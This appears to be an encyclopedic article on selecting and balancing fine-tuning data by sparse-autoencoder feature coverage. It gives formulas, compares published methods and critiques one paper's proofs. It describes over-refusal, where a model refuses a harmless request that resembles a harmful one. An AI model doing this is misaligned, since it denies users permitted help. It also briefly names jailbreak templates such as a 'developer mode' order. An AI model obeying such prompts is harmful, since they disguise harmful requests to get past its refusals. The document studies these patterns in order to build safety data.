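# Selecting and balancing fine-tuning data by sparse-feature coverage

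## What it means for training data to cover a model's features

Sparse-feature coverage measures how varied a training dataset is, using a language model's internal activity rather than the wording of the examples. A small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder splits that activity into many thousands of features, a good number of which match a pattern a person can describe, such as questions about burglary. A dataset covers a feature when at least one of its examples activates that feature. Since 2025, researchers have used the measure to pick small subsets of large datasets and to write new examples that fill gaps. Most of this work concerns fine-tuning, the stage of training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

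### Fine-tuning and its data

A language model starts out by learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but often fails to follow an instruction. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers go on training it with pairs: a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ that a good assistant would give. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the loss

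$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} -\log p_{i,t}(\theta)$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $p_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token of the $i$-th response, given the prompt and the response up to that point. No term in this formula stands for helpfulness or safety. The model learns to imitate whatever responses $\mathcal{D}$ holds, on the kinds of prompt that $\mathcal{D}$ holds, and so a great deal depends on which examples go in.

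$\mathcal{D}$ is usually a mixture of instruction data, which pair ordinary requests with useful answers, and safety data, which pair harmful requests with refusals. A small amount of safety data can have a large effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the mixture and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. But *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites the same earlier work for the finding that more than about 2,000 safety examples increase over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a user who asks how to kill a frozen computer program might get a lecture on violence.

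Fine-tuning datasets have nevertheless grown large. Alpaca, an early public instruction set, has 52,000 examples, and the more recent Tulu 3 pool has 939,000. Among safety sets, WildJailbreak has 262,000 examples and BeaverTails 334,000. Much of this data is repetitive. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) starts from the "substantial semantic redundancy" of large instruction collections, and *AlpaGasus* (2023) had already cut Alpaca to 9,000 examples and trained better models on them than on the full set. One explanation is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge before fine-tuning, which then teaches it mainly the form of a good answer. If that is right, a model that has already trained on many recipe requests learns little from another one.

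Yet the same collections have few examples of some topics. *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to label the queries in a group of public datasets with short topic tags. This produced more than 100,000 distinct tags, of which only 8,541 appeared at least 20 times. Some of the rare tags are inconsistent spellings of the same topic ("Information Retrieval" and "information_retrieval" counted as two), so the number of rare tags overstates the number of rare topics. Random sampling can still easily miss the topics that are rare. If a topic accounts for one example in 10,000, a random subset of 1,000 will miss it about nine times in ten.

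Safety data has its own gaps, which come from how developers make it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects acceptable refusals for a list of harmful prompts. Some prompts never yield one, so they drop out of the training set. A model also needs harmless examples that resemble the harmful prompts, so that it doesn't refuse a whole topic, but these can be fewer or less reliable than the refusals.

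### Older ways to judge examples

Cutting the repetition without losing the rare cases requires a measure of what a dataset contains. The oldest measures count words. For example, the type-token ratio is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) computed 11 diversity measures on 53 instruction datasets and found that the word-based ones barely separated datasets that trained good models from those that trained poor ones. Instruction datasets nearly always have a wide vocabulary, even when they lack variety in other ways.

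A second family of methods uses embeddings, vectors that place texts of similar meaning close together. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) use a rule called Repr Filter, which considers candidates one at a time and keeps an example only if its embedding is far enough from those already kept. Distance is a crude measure in crowded regions such as mathematics and code, where a model can learn different things from two problems with very similar embeddings.

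#InsTag (Lu et al.) uses a more readable measure of a dataset's diversity, the share of all known tags that occur in it at least once. Feature coverage is defined the same way, with features in place of tags.

Other methods ignore variety and rank examples by their estimated value. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) take the 1,000 examples with the longest responses, a surprisingly strong baseline. Other methods use a quality score, which rates how good an example is as supervision. *AlpaGasus* uses GPT-3.5-Turbo to grade examples from 1 to 5 and keeps those at 4.5 or above, while Liu and colleagues train a separate scoring model on ChatGPT's rankings of better and worse versions of the same response. Because these methods score each example separately, two identical excellent examples both get top marks and are both selected.

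In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) also object that word counts and general-purpose embeddings describe how texts differ but give little indication of which differences matter for the model's training. They instead examine the model's internal activity, using a sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, the activation vector $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$. In a model with eight billion parameters, $d$ is typically 4,096. Single entries of the vector (neurons) tend to respond to unrelated things, which makes the vector hard to interpret entry by entry. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (Ma, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that responds both to academic citations and to HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends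 to a website. Two unrelated datasets could therefore activate that neuron to a similar degree.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) starts from a leading hypothesis, called superposition, that the model has learned more features than the layer has dimensions and stores them as overlapping directions. This can work only if few features are active at once, since otherwise they would interfere. That suggests undoing superposition by looking for many more directions than the layer has dimensions and requiring that only a few of them account for any given vector.

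A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector into a longer vector $z$ with $n$ entries, where $n$ is much larger than $d$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original from $z$. In the standard version, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) sets it out,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

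Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is an $n \times d$ matrix, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a $d \times n$ matrix, and the $b$ terms are offsets; training sets them all. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Each entry of $z$ is a **feature**, and its value is the strength with which the feature is active on that token. If $d_i$ stands for the $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the second equation becomes

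$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

so the SAE rewrites the activation vector as a weighted sum of feature directions, and every feature with $z_i = 0$ drops out of the sum.

To make most of them drop out, the training loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of all feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. A feature therefore tends to stay active only where it lowers the first term by more than it raises the second.

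The other common design, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. Suppose the encoder gives five features the scores 6, 2, 0.3, −1 and −4. ReLU keeps the three positive scores, while TopK with $k = 2$ keeps only 6 and 2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that TopK gave more accurate reconstructions than ReLU at the same sparsity, and much of the work on data selection uses TopK.

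Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a typical sparse autoencoder. It has 131,072 features, 32 for each dimension of its input vector, and keeps $k = 128$ of them per token, or about one in a thousand. They tried several values of $k$ and note that a larger $k$ reconstructs the vector better but makes the features harder to interpret.

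Neither loss has a term for readability. Sparsity makes a feature more likely to correspond to a single idea but doesn't guarantee it, which is why *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) calls a feature only a candidate unit of analysis. Features also come without names, so to find out what one responds to, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and read them or have a language model summarize them.

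In *Less is Enough*, the ten text fragments that most strongly activate feature 2039 include "would be good to target for burglary?" and "would be the easiest people to rob?", and GPT-4o mini summarised them as inquiries about robbery and burglary. Feature 46477, from the same SAE, is just as consistent but far less useful, since all ten of its top fragments are the word "According".

### From features to coverage

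A dataset's coverage is the share of target features that fire on at least one of its examples. Target features are those relevant to the behaviour in question, which excludes features like the one for "According". To measure coverage, one runs every example through the language model and the SAE and records which target features fire, meaning that their activation, pooled over the example's tokens, exceeds a chosen threshold.

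Suppose a safety dataset contains 200 questions about burglary and none about cheating in exams. The questions activate feature 2039 but not feature 17612, which in *Less is Enough* responds to requests for help with cheating on tests. Fifty more burglary questions would not change the coverage unless they also touched on something else, but one question about hiding a phone during a final exam would probably raise it. Nobody has to list "exam cheating" as a category beforehand. Feature 17612 is a target, meaning that a good dataset should activate it, because it fires on the anchor dataset, a large reference corpus for the task. A dataset's missing features are the target features that none of its examples activate.

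Given such a list and a large pool of candidate examples, one can select the subset that covers the most target features within a fixed budget. If the pool itself lacks examples for some of these features, one can have a language model write them and check with the SAE that the new text activates the features.

The idea dates from February 2025, when Yang, Nie and colleagues at Meta used SAE features to choose varied subsets of instruction data. A month later, Ma and colleagues used SAE activations to find the training examples most similar to a target task. In February 2026, *Less is Enough* used features to guide the writing of new examples instead of the selection of existing ones. In May, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, applied feature-guided writing to safety data, and Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, extended the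 approach to organising data for reinforcement learning. Three papers followed in November. Li, Yu and colleagues count only features that fire more often on safety data than on ordinary instructions, taking up the Meta paper's closing suggestion that data selection might make models safer. Cui and colleagues arrange features from broad to narrow and weight examples by quality; their SAE takes embeddings of whole conversations as input instead of a language model's token-by-token activations. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, depart furthest from the original idea, since they rank features by how strongly and steadily they are active and favour examples that express the top few.

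For all these methods, whether the method raises coverage is a separate question from whether higher coverage changes how the trained model behaves. Counting the features that the data activates answers the first question without any fine-tuning, and a method that adds examples because they activate new features will almost certainly raise coverage. The second question requires fine-tuning a model on the high-coverage set, fine-tuning the same model on a comparison set of equal size, and testing both. Even a clear difference may have another cause. In the Alpaca data, Yang, Nie and colleagues found that the number of active features rises closely with the length of the text (a correlation of 0.92), and Zhao and colleagues had already shown that long responses make strong training data on their own. A high-coverage subset might therefore train a better model simply because its examples are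 long.

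## Computing a coverage score for a dataset

A coverage score depends on the model and its SAE, the layer, the text to encode, the method of pooling over tokens, the threshold and the list of target features. Published methods differ in most of these choices. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same SAE, threshold and list of target features.

| Work | Model and layer | Features in the SAE | Text encoded | Threshold | Target features |
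|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Nie and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, final layer | 131,072 | Queries | 10 | All |
| *Less is Enough* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 16 of 32 | 65,536 | Text after the chat template's prefix | 0 | Language model's judgement |
| *Qwen-Scope* (safety data) | Qwen3-8B, layer 30 of 36 | About 65,000 | Prompts | 0 | Language model's judgement |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Base, layer 24 of 32 | 131,072 | Prompts | 0 | Comparison of firing rates |
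| Cui and colleagues | Qwen3-8B embeddings | 16,384 | Whole conversations | None; at most 64 features per example | All |

### The model, its SAE and the layer

An SAE belongs to one layer of one model. Its features are directions in that layer's activation space, so feature 2039 of one SAE is unrelated to feature 2039 of another.

Some researchers train their own SAEs. Yang, Nie and colleagues trained theirs on 10 billion tokens of web text, using 32 GPUs. The SAE in *Less is Enough* was trained on only about 113 million tokens of user queries from instruction datasets, which took 4.4 hours on four GPUs. Others use a public SAE. Li, Yu and colleagues took theirs from Llama Scope, a collection for Llama-3.1-8B-Base, and the Qwen team used one from its own release.

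The training text affects which features an SAE has, since it is unlikely to learn a feature for a pattern that is rare in that text. When Li, Yu and colleagues trained the Llama Scope SAE further on an equal mixture of safety text and general text, it gained features for templates of jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. One such template orders the model into a "developer mode". If an SAE has no feature for some kind of request, a dataset can lack that kind entirely without affecting its coverage.

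The model that supplies the features can be different from the one being fine-tuned. Yang, Nie and colleagues used features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to pick training data for Llama 2 13B, an older and larger model. Li, Yu and colleagues argue that this is fine because the SAE only describes how varied the prompts are. But it weakens one of the original arguments for the method. A feature missing from the data is then a pattern that some other model represents, which is less direct evidence of what the fine-tuned model needs in its training data.

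Yang, Nie and colleagues chose the last layer. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues chose the middle one because their SAE reconstructed layer 8 less accurately than layer 16, and because layers near the output specialise in predicting the next token. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team describes a way to choose a layer with little computation for a related task, detecting toxic text. For each layer, they find the feature whose firing rate differs most between toxic and clean examples, then pick the layer where this difference is largest. That layer was usually the best one for detection or close to it. The method needs labelled examples of both kinds, which a developer of safety data normally has.

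### The text to encode

A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt and a response, but most of these methods encode only the prompt. Li, Yu and colleagues run prompts alone through the model. In *Qwen-Scope*, a feature fires on an example if it is active anywhere in the prompt. Yang, Nie and colleagues assign a set of features to each query, but do not specify in their main text whether they also encode the response. Cui and colleagues encode the whole conversation. Jing and colleagues, who organise mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, encode the problem and its solution separately and keep both results.

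This choice limits what a score can detect. Suppose one dataset pairs 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals, and another pairs the same prompts with detailed help. A score computed only from prompts would be identical for the two datasets, although they would train very different models. Prompt coverage measures the range of situations in the data, not how well the responses handle them, so developers have to check the responses some other way. The Qwen team, for instance, labels each new prompt as harmful or benign, generates a refusal or a helpful answer to match, and uses the SAE only to check the prompt.

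Encoding the responses too would separate the two datasets in this example. It would also add features for the answers' style and length, which may have little to do with the behaviour the developer wants to train.

### Pooling over tokens and applying the threshold

The SAE produces a separate set of activations for every token, while coverage needs one answer per example: does the feature fire or not? The usual way to get it is max pooling, which takes the highest value that the feature reaches on any token. If $z_f(x,t)$ is the activation of feature $f$ on token $t$ of example $x$, the pooled activation is

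$$g_f(x) = \max_{t \ge t_0} z_f(x,t)$$

where $t_0$ is the first token that counts. In *Less is Enough*, $t_0$ comes after the opening tokens of the chat template, the fixed text that a chat model expects around every message. These tokens are the same in every example, so any feature that they activated would fire on the entire dataset. Li, Yu and colleagues likewise leave out padding, the filler tokens that bring prompts in a batch to equal length.

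Taking the maximum preserves brief signals. If a feature activates at 5 on one token of a 100-token prompt and at zero on the others, its maximum is 5 but its mean is only 0.05. One phrase about burglary in a long message is enough to make the burglary feature fire. Jing and colleagues also compute the mean, to capture patterns that persist through a text.

Max pooling also lets longer texts fire more features. The SAE in *Less is Enough* keeps at most 20 features per token, so a 10-token prompt can fire at most 200 features, while a query of 178 tokens, the average in its training data, could in principle fire 3,560. The real number is lower because neighbouring tokens share features. When the Qwen team compares test benchmarks instead of training data, it avoids this effect by reading only the last token of each question. That token can reflect everything before it, but each question then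 gets only 50 or 100 features, however much it contains.

The next step turns the pooled activation into a yes or a no:

$$h_f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g_f(x) > \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$ is the activation threshold, and feature $f$ fires on example $x$ when $h_f(x) = 1$. Most of these methods set $\delta$ to 0. With a TopK SAE, a feature then fires if, on at least one token, it is among the $k$ strongest and has a positive value, however small. Yang, Nie and colleagues set the threshold to 10 so that only strong activations count. Activation scales differ between SAEs, so a threshold of 10 on one is not necessarily stricter than a threshold of 1 on another.

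After this step, each example is just a list of feature numbers. The features that fire somewhere in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ form the union of these lists:

$$F(\mathcal{D}) = \{\, f : h_f(x) = 1 \text{ for at least one } x \in \mathcal{D} \,\}$$

Storing the pooled values as well as the lists makes it possible to try other thresholds later without running every example through the model again.

Running the examples once takes fairly little compute. Li, Yu and colleagues measured 10.7 milliseconds per example on a single GPU. At that speed, the 262,000 examples of WildJailbreak would take about 47 minutes. Jing and colleagues encoded 103,022 mathematics problems in about one GPU-hour.

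Cui and colleagues' SAE takes a single embedding per conversation, so they don't need to pool SAE activations. Each example therefore has at most 64 active features, regardless of its length. But each feature describes the conversation as a whole, so a single sentence on an unusual subject may affect the embedding too little to activate any feature. They also add up activation strengths instead of recording only whether each feature is active.

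### Choosing the target features

The simplest policy is to count every feature, as Yang, Nie and colleagues do. It requires no judgement about which features matter, which suits general instruction data, where almost any subject might come up. But it gives the feature for the word "According" the same weight as the one for burglary. Li, Yu and colleagues object that an example can then rank highly because of features irrelevant to the task.

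A second policy is to have a language model read descriptions of the features and decide which are relevant. *Less is Enough* uses GPT-4o mini, which first summarizes each feature's top text fragments, or answers "Cannot Tell" if it finds no pattern. In a separate query, it checks the summary against the fragments. It then follows a written rubric to rate the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". Features rated "Maybe" or higher are kept, so the list includes many doubtful cases.

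Two human annotators checked a random sample of the features that GPT-4o mini had selected. Both annotators judged 84% to 86% of them relevant, depending on the task, and both rejected 4% to 6%. The rest were unclear, or the annotators disagreed about them. The sample contained only selected features, so the check doesn't measure how many relevant features GPT-4o mini missed.

In the Qwen team's version, a judge model scores each feature's relevance from 0 to 1, and the team keeps the features that score above a cutoff. The number kept depends on the SAE and the judge. When Li, Yu and colleagues tried this approach for comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash marked 11,470 of 129,130 feature descriptions (about 9%) as related to safety.

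For their main method, Li, Yu and colleagues dispense with descriptions and compare how often each feature fires on safety data and on general data. Their safety data for this step is TRIDENT-Edge, a public set of 19,000 examples, and their general data is Alpaca. If $p_f$ is the share of a dataset's prompts on which feature $f$ fires, its log-odds are

$$\mathrm{logodds}(p_f) = \log\frac{p_f + \epsilon}{1 - p_f + \epsilon}$$

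where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and the logarithm of zero. The safety score is the difference between the two datasets:

$$\mathrm{Score}(f) = \mathrm{logodds}\big(p_f^{\mathrm{safe}}\big) - \mathrm{logodds}\big(p_f^{\mathrm{gen}}\big)$$

Every feature with a score above zero becomes a target.

The logarithm lets rare features score highly. Suppose one feature fires on 1% of safety prompts and 0.01% of general prompts, and another fires on 60% and 50%. The plain difference in firing rates is about 1 percentage point for the first feature and 10 for the second, so it ranks the second far higher. The log-odds score is about 4.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The first feature is a hundred times as common in safety data, which makes it a much better sign of a safety topic. The Qwen team uses the plain difference to build its toxicity detector, where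 a feature that fires on few toxic texts is of little use. Rare features matter more for coverage, because a dataset is most likely to lack rare topics.

In the published scores, a feature for the legal implications of copying media scores 15.87, one for biological weapons scores 15.19, and one for punctuation scores −7.27. The two high scores are too large to be simple ratios of firing rates. The lowest nonzero firing rate on Alpaca's 52,000 examples is one in 52,000, which corresponds to log-odds of about −10.9. At that rate, the copyright feature would have to fire on more than 99% of the safety prompts to score 15.87. It almost certainly never fires on Alpaca, in which case the size of its score depends partly on the value of $\epsilon$. This does little harm to the method, which uses the score's sign to choose targets and its size only to break ties between prompts.

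A cutoff at zero, however, admits even a feature that fires on 31% of safety prompts and 30% of general ones. Li, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some features on their list are only loosely related to safety, such as one for health statistics. Another responds to academic roles, and it passes because role-playing as a researcher is common in the harmful prompts and rare in Alpaca's. They accept these extras because they consider missing a real risk worse than covering an irrelevant feature.

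The comparison also can't target a feature that never fires on the safety data, because such a feature can't score above zero, and this limitation matters more for finding gaps. If TRIDENT-Edge had no prompts about blackmail, for example, the list would omit any feature specific to blackmail, and a subset could reach full coverage without any examples of blackmail. The method can therefore show what a subset leaves out of the pool, but not what the pool itself lacks. A language model that reads feature descriptions can mark a feature as relevant even if no available example activates it, but the published versions also start from existing text. *Less is Enough* counts only relevant features that fire on its anchor dataset, and the Qwen team identified the targets for its coverage experiment from a sample of WildJailbreak.

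### From lists of features to a score

Suppose there are eight target features and a dataset of five examples, which activate the target features {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3} and {1, 5}. Together they activate features 1 to 5, so coverage is 5/8, and features 6, 7 and 8 are missing.

*Qwen-Scope* defines this score as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{|F(\mathcal{D}) \cap \mathcal{T}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

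in slightly different notation, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of target features and the bars stand for the number of features in a set. Yang, Nie and colleagues, who have no target list, use the raw count $|F(\mathcal{D})|$. If the five examples also fire 40 features outside the target list, the raw count is 45. It has no obvious ceiling, because nobody knows how many of the SAE's 131,072 features a good instruction dataset ought to fire. It can therefore rank two datasets but can't tell how complete either of them is.

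*Less is Enough* calls its score Feature Activation Coverage (FAC) and divides by the target features that the anchor dataset fires, instead of by all target features. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the anchor dataset, the formula as printed is

$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{|F(\mathcal{D}) \cap \mathcal{T}|}{|F(\mathcal{A}) \cap \mathcal{T}|}$$

This compares the sizes of two sets without checking that they contain the same features. If the anchor dataset fires only features 1 to 4 in the example above, the five examples score 5/4, or 125%. Worse, a dataset that fired features 5 to 8 would score 100% while covering nothing that the anchor dataset covers. To stay at or below 1, the numerator should count only the target features that fire on both datasets:

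$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{|F(\mathcal{D}) \cap F(\mathcal{A}) \cap \mathcal{T}|}{|F(\mathcal{A}) \cap \mathcal{T}|}$$

The five examples then score 4/4, and the dataset that fires features 5 to 8 scores 0.

The percentages in *Less is Enough* appear to use an even narrower denominator. For toxicity detection, the researchers found 214 target features that fired on the anchor dataset but not on their starting data, and they wrote new examples to fill these gaps. The new examples have a FAC of 81.78%, which is 175 out of 214. Another task had 7 missing features and a score of 71.43%, or 5 out of 7. The scores for the remaining tasks also match whole numbers of missing features. A FAC of 82% therefore seems to mean that the new data filled 82% of the gaps, not that it covers 82% of everything the anchor dataset covers, so it isn't directly comparable to a Cov score of 82%.

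All these scores ignore how often a feature fires. In the example, features 1 and 2 fire four times each, feature 3 fires twice, and features 4 and 5 fire once. Removing the second example, {1, 2}, would leave coverage at 5/8, and so would adding a hundred copies of it. Removing the last example would lower coverage to 4/8, since nothing else fires feature 5. A simple count for each feature brings out this imbalance:

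$$n_f(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} h_f(x)$$

When there is room for more data, the Qwen team suggests using such counts to find features that fire on only a few examples, and treating those as gaps to fill too.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether the missing information matters by comparing ordinary FAC with two weighted versions, one that weights each feature by how often it fires and one that uses its average strength. On a toxicity detection test scored out of 100, the three models were within 1.3 points of one another. This is limited evidence that frequency can be ignored. Their method kept 200 new examples for 214 missing features, or about one per feature, so there was probably little imbalance for the weights to correct. The imbalance may be much greater in a large collection of real prompts, where one feature may fire thousands of times and another only once.

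A feature's activation strength affects the score only by determining whether the feature passes the threshold. Suppose feature 5 fires in one example, where it peaks at 0.6, and the other four active features all peak above 1. Coverage is 5/8 at a threshold of 0.5, but 4/8 at a threshold of 1 because feature 5 no longer counts. The drop can be much larger on real data. For the toxicity examples in *Less is Enough*, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lowers FAC from 81.8% to 45.8%.

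## How far the score can be trusted

Raising coverage is only worthwhile if it helps to train better models, and researchers differ on how reliably the score predicts this. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team treats coverage as a first-pass estimate, not a complete measure of whether a dataset is adequate for training. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues call FAC, their version of the score, the primary driver of performance gains, based on a correlation and a theoretical argument.

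### The correlation with performance

In their main test, they fine-tune a model to classify user queries as toxic or safe, then test it on ToxicChat, a set of 2,853 real queries, of which 7.33% are toxic. They score the model by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the model ranks toxic queries above safe ones. Random guessing would score about 7 out of 100. Across training datasets made by different synthesis methods, FAC and AUPRC have a Pearson correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect upward straight-line relationship.

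The researchers repeated the analysis on three other kinds of task. Reward modelling means predicting which of two answers people prefer. Behaviour steering means pushing a model towards or away from a trait by adding a vector to its activations. The two traits were sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) and survival instinct. The Spearman correlation compares only the datasets' rankings.

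| Task | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reward modelling | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Steering: sycophancy | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Steering: survival instinct | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Instruction following | 0.72 | 0.88 |

These correlations are high, but they rest on very few datasets. Li, Wu and colleagues don't state how many, but there are probably ten at most, since their main comparison has eight synthetic datasets, a baseline and the full human-annotated dataset. With ten independent datasets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.95, and from 0.17 to 0.93 for the 0.72 on instruction following. The steering results are weaker evidence still, because those two tasks had only five and seven missing features, so FAC could take only six or eight different values.

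Most of the datasets also have similar scores. In the main toxicity results, six of the ten AUPRC scores lie between 49.5 and 52.1, with standard deviations of 2.3 to 6.4. If these are the scores behind the correlation, it comes mostly from the other four datasets. The researchers built one of those four themselves to have a high FAC, and it has the highest AUPRC. A different procedure produced its examples, so it differs from the other datasets in more than coverage.

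For comparison, Li, Wu and colleagues also correlated AUPRC with older measures of diversity. The correlation was −0.58 for the measure that counts distinct words, −0.33 for distinct word pairs, and −0.66 for distinct pairs of parts of speech. It was 0.57 for a measure of how evenly word pairs are distributed. Measures of how widely the texts' embeddings spread had weak and inconsistent correlations. With ten datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so most of these are hard to distinguish from zero.

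FAC clearly does better than the other measures, but it also uses information about the task that they lack. Its target features are those a language model labelled as relevant to toxicity, whereas a count of distinct words does not depend on the task. A topic list written for toxicity detection might also have outperformed the general measures. In a separate experiment, the researchers vary the share of missing features that the new data covers, which gives better evidence that coverage itself matters.

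### The theoretical argument

Li, Wu and colleagues also try to derive the importance of coverage from a bound on generalisation error, the difference between a model's average loss on the task and its average loss on its training examples. Let $P$ be the distribution of texts in the real task, $Q$ the distribution from which the synthetic training examples come, and $C$ the largest possible loss on one example. Their theorem is

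$$\mathrm{Err} \;\le\; \underbrace{2C\,\Delta_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q)}_{\text{distribution gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big|R_Q - \hat{R}_S\big|}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. $R_Q$ is the model's expected loss on new examples from $Q$, and $\hat{R}_S$ is its average loss on the examples it trained on. The first term is large if the synthetic texts differ from real ones, and the second is large if the training examples poorly represent what the generator writes.

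The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it is unlikely to give a useful limit. If $\Delta_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is 0.5, the first term already equals $C$, which is the most that two average losses between 0 and $C$ can differ. A distance of 0.5 is not extreme, since it means the best possible test would classify 75% of queries correctly as synthetic or real, given equal numbers of each. The theorem also assumes that the loss has an upper bound, but the researchers note later that language model losses often don't have one.

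**The distribution gap.** To bring in the SAE, they bound the total variation distance by a sum of two quantities:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{KL}(P_Z \,\|\, Q_Z) + \varepsilon\big)}$$

$P_Z$ and $Q_Z$ are the distributions of SAE activations on real and synthetic texts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. $\varepsilon$ covers differences between texts that have the same activations. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that $\varepsilon$ can be large even when the activations match perfectly, and they try to limit it by including real text fragments in the generator's prompts.

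They can't minimise the KL term directly, so they replace it with something simpler. They spread probability evenly over the target features that fire on the anchor dataset, do the same for the target features that fire on the synthetic data, and take the divergence between these two uniform distributions. If the sets contain $a$ and $s$ features, the result is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{uniform}} = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if any of the } a \text{ features is missing} \\ \log(s/a) & \text{if none is missing} \end{cases}$$

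The divergence is infinite whether one feature is missing or two hundred are. To make it finite, the researchers give every target feature a small extra probability. Each missing feature then adds a fixed penalty, whose size depends on the extra probability they choose. This largely amounts to counting missing features, which the argument was supposed to justify.

The uniform version has no proven connection to the divergence it replaces. Suppose a burglary feature fires on 50% of real queries and an exam-cheating feature on 1%, and these rates are reversed in the synthetic data. Both features fire in both datasets, so the uniform divergence is zero. But the probability of a burglary query differs by 49 percentage points, so the total variation distance is at least 0.49 and the original bound is nearly useless.

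Another part of the same proof shows that a closer match requires each feature to fire *equally often* in the two datasets. Covering a rare feature can make it too frequent in the new data. For example, a feature that fires on one of the 8,637 anchor examples for toxicity detection and one of the 200 new examples is 43 times as frequent in the new data. This may help training, but the bound doesn't show that it does.

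The limit that the researchers derive for the second term, the sampling error, grows with the entropy of the synthetic dataset, a measure of how unpredictable its texts are. They then claim that requiring more missing features to activate always lowers the entropy of the texts that remain possible, but it can raise it. Suppose a generator writes one common query with probability 0.9 and each of ten rare queries with probability 0.01, which gives an entropy of about 0.8 bits. If only the rare queries activate the missing feature, requiring that feature leaves ten equally likely queries, and the entropy rises to about 3.3 bits.

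The mistake is to apply a fact about averages to a single case. Learning whether a feature fires lowers entropy on average. In this example, the average is about 0.33 bits (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 3.3), because the entropy is zero when the feature doesn't fire. But the method always requires the feature to fire, and entropy rises when it does.

Even a correct version of the proof would not describe the method. The proof applies to texts on which all the missing features fire at once, which for toxicity detection would mean 214 features in one query, whereas the method generates separate examples for separate features. The final inequality is also only a lower bound on the dataset's entropy, so reducing that bound doesn't necessarily reduce the entropy. Low entropy is also an odd goal for a method meant to produce variety, since a generator that always wrote the same query would have zero entropy.

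**Features against clusters.** A third proof, by Li, Wu and colleagues, compares SAE features with clusters of embeddings. The cluster method counts a feature as covered if the dataset contains an example from the cluster most associated with it. They can prove that SAE coverage is exact and cluster coverage only approximate because they define true coverage as SAE coverage. The reverse could be proved in the same way if true coverage were defined by clusters.

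Their experiment on this question is more informative. The model scored 38.97 at baseline and 45.57 with new toxicity examples written to fill under-represented embedding clusters. Examples written for randomly chosen SAE features gave 50.61, and examples for the missing target features gave 62.60. The five-point advantage of random features over clusters suggests that SAE features are useful in themselves, perhaps because they are easier to describe to a generator. The larger gain, from 50.61 to 62.60, comes from choosing which features to write for.

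### Different SAEs find different features

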